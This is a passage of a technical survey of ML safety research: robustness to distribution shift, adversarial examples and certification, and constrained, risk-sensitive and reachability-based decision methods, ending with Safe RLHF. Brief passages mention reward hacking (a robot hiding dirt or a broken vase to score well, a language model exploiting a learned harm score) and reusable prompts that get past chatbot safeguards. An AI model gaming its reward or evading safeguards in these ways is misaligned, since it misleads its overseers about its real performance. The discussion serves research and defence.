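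Where the line holds, a training method has to put a model above it to show a gain in robustness. A method that raises accuracy on foggy images from 82% to 88% may have done nothing specific about fog if ordinary accuracy also rose from 90% to 95%. The strong correlation also raises the question of whether some safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, which researchers later tested more widely.

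One important exception was a dataset of tissue images from breast cancer patients, in which the shifted images came from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from the new hospital. A hospital choosing between two such models would learn almost nothing from their ordinary test scores. This matters more than the near-perfect fit on CIFAR-10, because medical diagnosis was one of the applications the UDL organisers used to justify their workshop.

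The fit between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data also depended on the type of corruption. It was poor (R² = 0.44) when Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, but rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. The positive correlation therefore holds for many shifts that researchers have tested, but may not hold for a new one.

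### CLIP and large-scale pre-training

In an invited talk at UDL 2021, *Some Thoughts on Generalization, Robustness, and their application with CLIP*, Alec Radford (2021) argued that handling out-of-distribution inputs was so difficult that researchers should try to "dodge the problem altogether". The talk was about CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. If the training data are large and varied enough, many inputs that would have been unfamiliar to an ordinary classifier will resemble something in the training set.

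According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled examples. In the best case, it also closed 75% of what OpenAI called the robustness gap, the difference between performance on a benchmark and on less familiar data.

The amount of data doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Course slides from mlfoundations show that earlier models trained on far more data than usual were only slightly more robust, while CLIP was much more robust. The results also varied with the task. When Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on CIFAR-10 and a new version of its test set, the models were only slightly above the line for ordinary classifiers. ImageNet models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 were further above it. Models pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on the task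 itself improved on both ordinary and shifted satellite images but stayed on the same line. On wildlife photographs they followed a different line, possibly because ImageNet has more varied camera angles.

Radford's proposal also changes what a robustness test measures. A model trained on much of the web may do well on a supposedly unfamiliar image because it has seen thousands like it. This helps the user, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle something truly new. OATML's *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car* (2021), a post from an Oxford research group published a month before the talk, described learning from web captions as powerful but potentially dangerous. In driving, for example, the rare situations missing from the web may be the ones that matter most.

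Large-scale pre-training has since become the normal way to build AI systems, and the most prominent systems are now language models. None of the four main studies in this section tested a large language model, so their figures do not show how well current systems are calibrated. The definition of calibration still applies. If a model answers multiple-choice questions, a researcher can calculate the ECE from the probabilities it assigns to the options, exactly as for the cleaning robot.

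Calibration is harder to measure for free text, because a language model assigns probabilities to words, not to whether a claim is true. The model divides its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so a low probability for one wording does not mean that the model is likely to be wrong. Researchers can group answers by meaning or ask the model to state its confidence in words, but these methods can give different numbers for the same answer. A language model's calibration therefore depends on both the questions and the method used to obtain its confidence, and an ECE figure means little without both.

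## Tests against deliberately altered inputs

The largest group of papers at SafeML 2019 was about adversarial examples, and most research on them at the time used the same mathematical problem.

### The norm-ball problem

A tester starts with an image x and its correct label y, then adds a change δ to the pixels. The aim is to raise the model's loss L, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. A limit ε on the size of the change stops the tester from simply swapping in a different picture:

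δ* = argmax L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The permitted altered images form a ball of radius ε around the original. The ball's shape depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change. Suppose a tester changes three pixels by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.2. The ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line distance, √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.24. The ℓ₀ norm is the number of altered pixels, 3.

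Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found roughly these rules in well over fifty papers on defences. The usual score was the robust error, the share of test images for which some permitted change makes the model give a wrong answer.

A linear classifier with two features shows how a small change can flip a prediction. Suppose the cleaning robot rates how crumpled an object is (x₁) and how large it is (x₂), both from 0 to 1, and throws away anything with a positive score on 3x₁ − 2x₂. An object with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.7 scores 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4, so the robot throws it away. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.1 can reduce the score most by lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by the full 0.1. The score becomes 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the robot keeps the object.

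The largest possible drop in the score is ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, here 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. With more features, the sum has more terms. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so if every weight has size 0.05, changing each pixel by 0.01 can lower the score by 0.39. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.014. This is why a model can cope with random noise and still fail against an attacker.

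### Adversarial training

The most popular defence was to train on altered images. The developer looks for model parameters θ that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

During training, the developer first searches for a harmful change to each image, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the ball of allowed changes. The developer then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the altered image its original label, and repeats the process with new images.

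In the robot example, training might change the weights to 3 and −1. The object would then score 1.1, and the worst change would lower this only to 0.7, so the robot's answer would stay the same. Whether those weights work well depends on the other objects in the training data. Adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on unaltered images, partly because it makes the model rely less on features that are informative but easy to alter.

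For a linear classifier, the worst change follows from the signs of the weights. For a deep network, finding the worst change is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. PGD finds a bad change but not necessarily the worst one, so a model can do well in a test because the search was poor. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later work had shown to be weaker than first reported. They suggested checking whether a defence does better against a stronger attacker than a weaker one. Such a result usually means that the test was incomplete, because the stronger attacker can do anything the weaker one can.

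### Attacks and certificates

A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable at a given image, but a failed attack does not prove that the model is safe there. A certificate proves that no change to the image within the allowed distance alters the model's answer. The share of images on which an attack succeeds is therefore a lower bound on the robust error, and the share that a verifier fails to certify is an upper bound.

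Exact verification is slow because the units in a network can be on or off in so many combinations. A common type of unit, the ReLU, passes on a positive input unchanged (on) and turns a negative one into zero (off). A network with 200 ReLUs has up to 2²⁰⁰ such combinations. One early exact method could take several hours to analyse a single example for a network with five inputs and 300 units.

Faster verifiers use a relaxation, which replaces each unit's exact behavior with a larger but simpler set of possibilities. For a unit whose input is between −1 and 1, the usual relaxation allows any pair of input and output in the triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). When the input is 0, the real output is 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5. If the model's answer holds for everything the relaxation allows, it also holds for the real network. If it doesn't, the check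 is inconclusive, because the failure may come from outputs that the network could never produce.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, accepted at SafeML, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked how much better such verifiers could get. They showed that many existing methods were versions of one approach, which relaxes each layer separately, and that all of them had a common limit. They computed this limit for real networks, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives ℓ∞-norm results for small networks of 200 hidden units that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. These results come from the full version of the paper, which followed the workshop.

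| Training method | ε | Error on unaltered images | Robust error: lower limit from PGD | Robust error: range from exact method | Robust error: upper limit from best relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.1% | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.3% | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% |
| Designed for certification | 0.1 | 4.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Designed for certification | 0.3 | 39.2% | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% |

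The exact method gives a range in the first two rows because it ran out of time on some images. For the adversarially trained network, the best relaxation put the upper limit on robust error at 61.6%, against 71.3% for a much faster relaxation. The exact method put robust error at 34.4% at most, so at least 27 points of the 61.6% came from the verifier rather than any weakness in the network. Salman and colleagues called this limit a barrier because no refinement within the same approach could get past it.

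The barrier mattered much less for networks trained to be easy to certify. At ε = 0.1, the one in the table had a robust error of 14.5%, at least 1.8 points below that of the adversarially trained network, and the relaxation came close to the exact figure. At ε = 0.3 the certificate was even tighter, but the network misclassified 39% of unaltered digits, too many for practical use. Salman and colleagues also noted that loose certificates can still be useful during training, and that their analysis did not cover some methods, such as randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

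A year later, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) described a tighter relaxation for individual units. A fast verifier based on it did better than the best possible verifier within the older approach, which showed that the barrier applied only to one large family of methods.

### When the correct label changes

A certificate shows that the model gives the same answer throughout the ball, which is desirable only if the correct answer also stays the same. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, also accepted at SafeML, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when the correct answer changes within the ball.

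Researchers distinguished two kinds of adversarial example. In a perturbation-based example, the model's answer changes although the correct label stays the same. In an invariance-based example, the correct label changes but the model's answer does not. A classifier that answers "7" to every image has no perturbation-based examples, because its answer never changes, but it is useless. A robot that has learned to ignore small changes might throw away a crumpled tissue with a ring on it, because the ring alters only a few pixels.

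Jacobsen and colleagues used an artificial task to show that testing a classifier against only perturbation-based or only invariance-based attacks can miss its weakness to the other kind. The classifier had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on an inner sphere of radius 1 or an outer sphere of radius 1.3. It measured the distance from the centre but ignored ten of the dimensions, and was still almost perfect on ordinary test data. A perturbation-based attack could move some of an outer point's length into the ignored dimensions, so that the classifier took it for an inner point. An invariance-based attack could add length to an inner point in the ignored dimensions until it lay on the outer sphere, without changing the classifier's answer. The first attack worked only on outer points and the second only on inner ones.

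They then tried this with MNIST, which many researchers considered the one dataset where the norm-ball problem was nearly solved. Their program altered each digit to look more like a similar training image of a different digit, without using the model under attack. Forty people then labelled the results. When the program could change a few pixels completely (a small ℓ₀ norm), at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a new label for 48 of 100 images. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.3 (the ℓ∞ norm), at least 70% agreed on a new label for only 14. The headline success rates of 55% and 21% are higher, apparently because they count the most common answer even when fewer than 70% gave it.

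Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that training for robustness can make a model more vulnerable to invariance-based examples, but their results only partly support this. On the successful few-pixel images, an undefended classifier agreed with the human label 54% of the time, compared with 38% for one designed to resist such changes. That is a difference of about nine images, and another defended model scored 58%. On the ℓ∞ images, the undefended classifier scored 0%, so the defended ones could not do worse. The study provides stronger evidence that robust models still make this kind of mistake than that robustness causes it.

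The problem probably extends beyond digits, because a norm does not measure meaning. Jacobsen and colleagues added nearly invisible noise with an ℓ₂ size of 24.3 to a photograph of a tennis ball. Removing the ball, which left a strawberry as the main object, was a smaller change of 23.2. Any ℓ₂ limit large enough to include the harmless noise would therefore also include the removal of the object.

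A smaller radius avoids this conflict but protects against fewer changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) made the condition precise: if every change within the radius preserves the correct label, invariance-based examples can exist only outside it. The paper also argued that data augmentation (adding altered copies of images to the training data) might reduce both kinds of error.

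### Unrealistic attackers

Gilmer and colleagues had already made a broader criticism in 2018. They thought that most papers on defences studied "abstract, toy games" while claiming to improve security. They did not object to research on attackers, but proposed that work on defences start from what a real attacker wants and can do.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | None found |
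| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that does not look or sound suspicious | An advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries a certain message or function | Spam email |
| Anything at all | A fake face to unlock a stolen phone |

The norm-ball problem is closest to the first row, the only one for which they could not find a convincing example. The match is still poor, because shifting an image by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change under any of the norms. They also questioned the popular example of a subtly altered stop sign. Someone who wanted self-driving cars to miss the sign could knock it over. That always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

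They tested their argument on the best MNIST defence of the time, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, by any amount, so that a person could still read every digit. The model misclassified every altered image. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the model, after a median of six attempts. A good score in the norm-ball problem therefore did not mean that a model could handle changes that people easily ignore.

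A defence that reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs can also be worse than no defence if attacks are rare. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a comparison in which one defended model was better than an undefended one only if an attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended model was never the best choice, however common attacks were.

### Goodfellow's case for dynamic defences

Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the 2018 paper but disagreed with parts of it. He presented his own view in his invited talk at SafeML, based on *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019). He agreed that researchers should look beyond small changes within a norm ball, but his main concern was that real attackers can repeat their attacks.

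Most benchmarks pick each starting image at random. In what Gilmer and colleagues called the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, then submits that image repeatedly. If the model's ordinary error rate is r, finding the first mistake takes 1/r attempts on average. With r = 0.02 and 10,000 submissions, the attacker needs about 50 attempts to find a mistake and can resubmit that image for the other 9,950, which gives a total error rate of about 99.5%. To keep the total at 5%, the model would need an ordinary error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000.

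Gilmer and colleagues took this as a reason to reduce models' ordinary errors, and criticised defences that increase them. Goodfellow thought that fewer errors would only delay the attacker, because one mistake is enough. Randomising the model's answers helps a little, but if its most likely answer to even one input is wrong, an attacker who repeats that input will succeed at least half the time. Goodfellow considered any fixed model a "sitting duck", so he thought a secure model would have to keep changing after its release.

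Goodfellow's simplest example was a classifier that stores every input and gives no answer when one is repeated. The attacker then needs a new mistake each time, and the error rate falls back to r or less. Goodfellow acknowledged the defence's obvious weaknesses. Two people may legitimately submit the same email to a spam filter, and an attacker could add a little noise to avoid an exact match. Someone with a copy of the model could also collect thousands of different mistakes in advance and use each one once. He presented the example only as proof that a changing model can do something no fixed model can, and expected a practical defence to combine several measures, including limits on how often each user can query the model.

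The average error rate is a reasonable measure of security when every attempt is risky, as when a person has to walk past a guard to test a disguise and could be arrested. It is less suitable when someone can upload many versions of a fake image to an automatic detector from anonymous accounts and needs only one to succeed. The SafeML panel on research priorities also recommended more work with realistic threat models, according to Krakovna.

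### The value of a simple problem

The main argument for the norm-ball problem is that researchers can measure it. Within a small enough ball, an altered image keeps its original label, so a computer can generate and score thousands of test cases without anyone having to label them. Gilmer and colleagues conceded that such clear rules had encouraged follow-up research. In the work on certificates, for example, the 2020 paper could show that it had passed the barrier only because Salman and colleagues had worked out exactly where the barrier was.

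Goodfellow also defended the problem as basic research that could reveal how networks fail, whether or not any attacker would follow its rules. According to the slides of his talk, *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples* (Goodfellow, 2019), he had helped to set up the problem and expected others to solve it fairly quickly, but it was still unsolved after more than 2,000 papers. Defences that worked at all tended to reach about 50% accuracy on anything harder than MNIST, usually for changes too small to see. He still considered the problem useful, but "definitely not the real task".

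Progress on the measure was therefore slow and did not transfer well. Gilmer and colleagues noted that the hope had been that solutions would generalise, but the most successful methods trained directly on the benchmark's own attack and failed against other kinds. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the invariance paper, gave a keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini), in which he compared three years of advances in image generation with six years of research on adversarial examples. He found the adversarial research "less impressive".

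All of these experiments used classifiers, mostly of images, and the norm ball is hard to transfer to language models because words, unlike pixels, cannot change by 0.01. Adding "not" to an instruction changes it by only one word but reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve the meaning. Any limit on the number of altered words would therefore have the same problem that Jacobsen and colleagues found with digits, probably in a worse form. Exact certification looks even less promising, because it ran out of time on networks of 200 units and language models have billions of parameters.

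The criticisms apply to chatbots better than the methods do. A chatbot user has no reason to start from a randomly chosen sentence and can usually type anything, which corresponds to the last row of the table of attackers. Once someone finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, other people can reuse it, much as in the test set attack. An operator can respond by updating filters or restricting accounts, which is a dynamic defence in Goodfellow's sense. Success is harder to measure than with digits, because people have to judge whether an answer is harmful, and they may disagree about that more often than about whether a digit is a 3 or an 8.

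## Mathematical guarantees for safe decisions

A certificate for a classifier covers one answer to one image, but an agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the situations it meets next. Much of the theory behind the Decision workshop of 2019 and the Control workshop of 2021 aimed to prove before deployment that the whole series will be acceptable. Every such proof depends on assumptions, most importantly that the designer has specified the right cost or reward and that the mathematics covers the real environment.

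### Constrained decision processes

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less. A constrained MDP adds a cost c_t at each step and a limit d on the expected total:

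maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

Suppose the cleaning robot can use two policies, and its owner will accept average damage of at most 0.25 per run.

| Policy | Average reward per run | Crashes | Average damage per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12 | 1 run in 100, with damage of 50 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 10 | None | 0 |

The fast policy exceeds the damage limit, and the careful one stays further below it than necessary. The best solution is to choose between them with a coin toss before each run, which gives an average reward of 11 and average damage of exactly 0.25.

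The Lagrangian turns the limit into a price λ on damage:

L(π, λ) = reward(π) − λ × (cost(π) − d)

The fast policy scores 12 − 0.25λ and the careful one 10 + 0.25λ. Both score 11 at λ = 4. The fast policy scores higher when λ is below 4, and the careful one does when λ is above 4. The multiplier therefore measures how quickly the best possible reward would rise if the owner relaxed the limit. Raising the limit by 0.01 would increase that reward by 0.04.

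In this example, the best reward within the limit equals the lowest value that the better policy's score can take as λ varies. The difference between these two numbers is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this gap is zero for any constrained MDP with bounded rewards and at least one policy that satisfies the constraints with some margin. Their proof relies on the fact that any two policies can be mixed, much like in the coin toss, to give a third that visits states and takes actions in any chosen proportion between the two.

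A zero gap does not mean that a fixed price will produce the right policy. At λ = 4 every mixture of the two policies scores 11, so the robot has no reason to prefer a fair coin. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed the same problem with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. They proposed to keep adjusting the price while the agent is in use:

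λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average recent cost − d))

With a step size η of 1 and a Lagrange multiplier of 3.9, the robot would use the fast policy until the multiplier rose to 4.15, then use the careful policy until it fell back to 3.9, and repeat the cycle. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that such an agent meets its constraints in the long run with probability one and earns close to the best possible reward. The guarantee does not cover shorter periods, and the robot in the example exceeds its limit half the time. Balakrishna and colleagues included a paper by the same four researchers in the Control workshop.

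A limit on average damage also allows rare disasters. The coin-tossing robot still crashes on one run in 200, and its average damage is 0.25. A robot that scuffs the furniture slightly on every run can have the same average, and so does one that starts a fire with damage of 5,000 on one run in 20,000.

The cost may also be wrong, for example if the robot can hide a broken vase from the camera that measures damage. Some researchers tried to learn constraints from people instead of writing them by hand. The Control workshop accepted two papers on this, "Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations" and "Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning".

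### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is roughly the average cost in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of runs. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, define it for a random cost Z and a share α of the worst cases:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + E[max(Z − w, 0)] / α }

When α = 1, this measure is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the largest possible cost. The table shows this measure for the three robots with the same average damage.

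| Damage | Average | CVaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on every run | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50 on one run in 200 | 0.25 | 5 | 50 |
| 5,000 on one run in 20,000 | 0.25 | 5 | 2,500 |

A limit of 1 on the 5% CVaR would allow the scuffing and rule out the crashes and the fire. But by this measure, the crashes and the fire are equally bad. To distinguish them, the designer would need a much smaller α, and therefore a reliable estimate of an event that happens once in 20,000 runs.

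An alternative is a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the cost exceeds some threshold. Chance constraints suit tasks with a clear failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, but they don't account for how far the cost exceeds the threshold. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) studied both kinds of limit in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, again using a Lagrangian. They proved only that their algorithms reach a locally optimal policy, one that no small change would improve, so a much better policy may exist.

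CVaR is harder to optimise than an average. The usual way to solve an MDP is to work backwards from later states to earlier ones, but *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that this method fails for CVaR. The right amount of caution depends on what has already happened during the run as well as on the current state. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Yinlam Chow, Shie Mannor and two colleagues added a changing risk level to the state and solved route-planning problems on grids with thousands of states. Chow and Mannor later helped to organise the Decision workshop.

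The same paper links risk to errors in the model. Suppose an adversary can change the transition probabilities at every step, as long as no complete run becomes more than η times as likely as before. The highest expected cost the adversary can cause is the CVaR with α = 1/η. For the robot that crashes on one run in 200, a 5% CVaR corresponds to η = 20. The adversary can raise the crash rate to one in ten, for an expected damage of 5, as in the table. Limiting CVaR therefore also protects against some errors in the probabilities. It doesn't protect against events the model leaves out, such as a fire with a modeled probability of zero, because multiplying zero by 20 still gives zero.

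### Robust decision processes

A robust MDP deals with doubts about the model directly. The designer specifies a set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π the minimum over P in 𝒫 of E[Σ γᵗ r_t]

Suppose the owner knows only that the fast policy crashes on between 0.5% and 3% of runs. At 3%, the worst case, the policy's average damage is 1.5, so the robot can use it on only one run in six to be sure of staying within the limit of 0.25. Not knowing the exact crash rate therefore reduces the average reward from 11 to about 10.3. If the true rate is 5%, the guarantee fails, because average damage rises to about 0.42.

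Most practical methods assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case for each state and action is independent of the others. This makes the problem manageable but the solutions very pessimistic, because the worst case can occur at every step. Without this assumption, the general problem is NP-hard. Chow, Tamar and Mannor saw their error budget, which the adversary must spread over a whole run, as a less conservative option that remains solvable.

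### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation lets a designer use old records to check whether a new policy is at least as good as the baseline, without risking an accident. The simplest method, importance sampling, weights each recorded run by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

Suppose the old policy turns left at each junction half the time, and the new one does so 90% of the time. A recorded run with ten left turns gets a weight of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 357. The new policy would produce such a run 35% of the time, but the old policy does so only once in 1,024 runs. With 1,000 records, about a third of the estimate depends on a single run, which may be missing from the data. This problem, which researchers call the curse of horizon, gets exponentially worse with the number of steps.

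At the workshop, a speaker from Cornell covered *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019), which gives the smallest error that any regular method can achieve as the data grow, under three sets of assumptions. If the environment's rules can change over time or depend on the whole history, reliable evaluation over a long horizon is possible only when the two policies are similar. In the history-dependent case, the weights must grow more slowly than γ⁻ᵗ. With γ = 0.99, that is growth of about 1% per step, compared with 80% in the robot example.

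Estimation is much easier if the rules never change and depend only on the current state, because the designer can compare how often each policy visits each state instead of comparing complete runs. Even one long record may be enough, and the mean squared error falls in inverse proportion to the total number of recorded steps. Kallus and Uehara's method combines the ratios of these visit frequencies with a prediction of future reward, and its estimate converges to the correct value if either the ratios or the prediction does.

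These results require that the old policy has visited every state the new one will visit, and that the starting point eventually stops affecting the process. The state must also include everything relevant. For example, if a robot's brakes wear out, the assumption of constant rules fails unless the state includes brake wear. Finale Doshi-Velez argued in her talk that statistical methods will always have such limits. According to the abstract by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, her group was looking for sets of different policies that could not be distinguished using the data, so that human experts could choose among them.

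### Distributionally robust optimisation

The Decision workshop's organisers had complained that robust methods give up too much performance. A talk from EPFL, a university in Lausanne, addressed how much caution a designer needs with only a limited sample. The talk shared its title, *From Data to Decisions*, with a 2017 paper by Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn.

The paper is about a decision-maker who uses past data to predict the expected cost of a decision. Disappointment occurs when the true expected cost is higher than the prediction. A cautious prediction makes this less likely, but too much caution rules out good decisions. Van Parys and colleagues therefore looked for the lowest predictions for which the probability of disappointment falls at least as fast as e^(−rT), where T is the number of samples and the decision-maker chooses r. They proved that there is a single best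 answer:

predicted cost = max of E_P[cost] over all P with D(P̂ ‖ P) ≤ r

Here P̂ is the distribution of the data, and the relative entropy D measures how poorly another distribution P fits the data. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes the general approach as choosing the decision that does best under the worst distribution in an "ambiguity set". The 2017 result shows which set to use for this purpose.

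The table applies the formula to the robot's crashes, each causing damage of 50. It treats e^(−rT) as the probability of disappointment and sets that probability at 5%.

| Recorded runs | Crashes | Observed crash rate | Rate to plan for | Predicted average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 5.6% | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |

With more data, the robot can be less cautious, and it has to plan for crashes even if it has never had one. Planning for unseen crashes is an advantage over the CVaR adversary, which can only multiply probabilities that are already above zero. But the proof assumes a finite list of scenarios, so a fire counts only if it has been listed and given a cost. The proof also assumes independent samples and a single decision. Ten runs on the same wet floor are not independent, and a series of decisions requires further theory.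 By 2021, a paper at the Control workshop had combined this approach with chance constraints.

### Reachability analysis

Marco Pavone's talk at the Decision workshop was about self-driving cars that share the road with people. If such a car followed a simple safety rule of avoiding every place another car could reach in the next few seconds, it could have nowhere to go on a busy road, because the rule ignores its ability to react later.

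Backward reachability starts from the collision instead. The backward reachable set contains every situation from which the other driver could force a collision, whatever the self-driving car does. Outside this set, the self-driving car always has at least one way to avoid a collision. Similarly, a cleaning robot moving at 1 metre per second towards a vase, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second each second, needs 0.25 metres to stop. It can therefore move freely until it is 0.25 metres away, and then it must brake.

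*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to a full-size car. The car's controller normally follows a planned route. When the car gets close to the unsafe set, the controller considers only actions that preserve an escape and picks the one that stays closest to the plan. In tests, the car swapped lanes at about 8 metres per second with a virtual car that a person steered with a joystick. The controller was almost as safe as one that switches to the strongest evasive action, but it braked and swerved less.

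The car still entered the unsafe set during the tests, which should not happen according to the theory. Leung and colleagues blamed differences between the real car and their model of it. Similarly, in the vase example, if a wet floor halves the robot's braking power, the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop, and a rule based on 0.25 metres will fail.

The calculation also becomes impractical as the situation gets more complex. For two cars described by seven numbers, the grid had about 10 million points and took roughly 70 hours to compute. Adding an eighth number with nine grid values would make the grid nine times larger. The team therefore handled the other car and a roadside wall separately, so their method did not guarantee avoiding both at once. An earlier version of the paper, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018), conceded that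 absolute safety on a crowded road "may not be realistic".

### Delegation to an adviser

The methods above need a model or data before the agent starts. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), presented at SafeML 2019, includes a theorem about an agent that has to learn where some mistakes are permanent. A state is called a trap if the agent can never make up its losses from there. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 at every step and another stops all rewards forever. If the agent does not know which is which, no algorithm can guarantee the right choice.

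The usual measure of learning is regret, the difference between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the agent. If regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the time horizon, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Earlier proofs of sublinear regret mostly assumed that there were no traps or divided time into episodes so that traps were not treated as fatal. Neither assumption is acceptable for surgery or spacecraft control.

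Kosoy's agent can ask an adviser to act in its place. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser's behaviour, and drops those that become very unlikely. At regular intervals it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely each seems, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it delegates the decision to the adviser and learns from the result.

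The adviser must never enter a trap and must choose the best action with at least some small probability ε. Under these conditions, regret grows in proportion to H^(3/4) and the number of delegations to H^(1/4), where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective time horizon. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, regret rises by a factor of 1,000 and the number of delegations by a factor of only 10. The adviser may be far from optimal, so the agent can end up performing much better than the adviser.

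The theorem is less useful in practice than these rates suggest. With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, the bound gives no guarantee until the horizon exceeds about 32 million steps, even if an unspecified constant in the formula is only 1. The true environment must be among the hypotheses, the numbers of states and actions must be finite, and the designer must configure the algorithm for a particular horizon in advance.

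The proof also takes the reward function as given. If that function rewards a floor that looks clean, hiding dirt may score highest. An honest adviser who never hides dirt would then fail the second condition, and the theorem would not apply.

### Constrained methods in 2025 and their use in language models

Recent research still uses many of the same tools. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) includes a method that maximises expected reward under a limit on the CVaR of a quantity such as speed. The method uses a Lagrangian to modify the reward at each step, so it can work with an existing learning algorithm.

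Combining constraints with an uncertain model is harder. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that the duality gap can be positive in a robust constrained MDP, using an example with only two states and two actions. The mixing argument behind the earlier zero-gap theorem fails here because different policies can have different worst cases. Methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier may therefore miss the best safe policy, although Ma and colleagues note that such methods can still succeed. Their algorithm uses no multiplier, and they proved that it gets close to the best safe policy. They tested it on a small grid world and a standard task in which a car must climb a hill, both much simpler than driving on a busy road.

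Developers use related ideas to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to score well on it. The usual objective includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which works like a Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier. Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, is closer to a constrained MDP. It uses separate models to score helpfulness and harm, and adjusts the weight on the harm score during training to keep the average below a limit.

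The weaknesses of constrained MDPs apply here too. An average over many prompts can hide a few very harmful answers, and the harm score is a learned estimate that the language model may learn to exploit. CVaR could help with the first problem if the harm scores are accurate.

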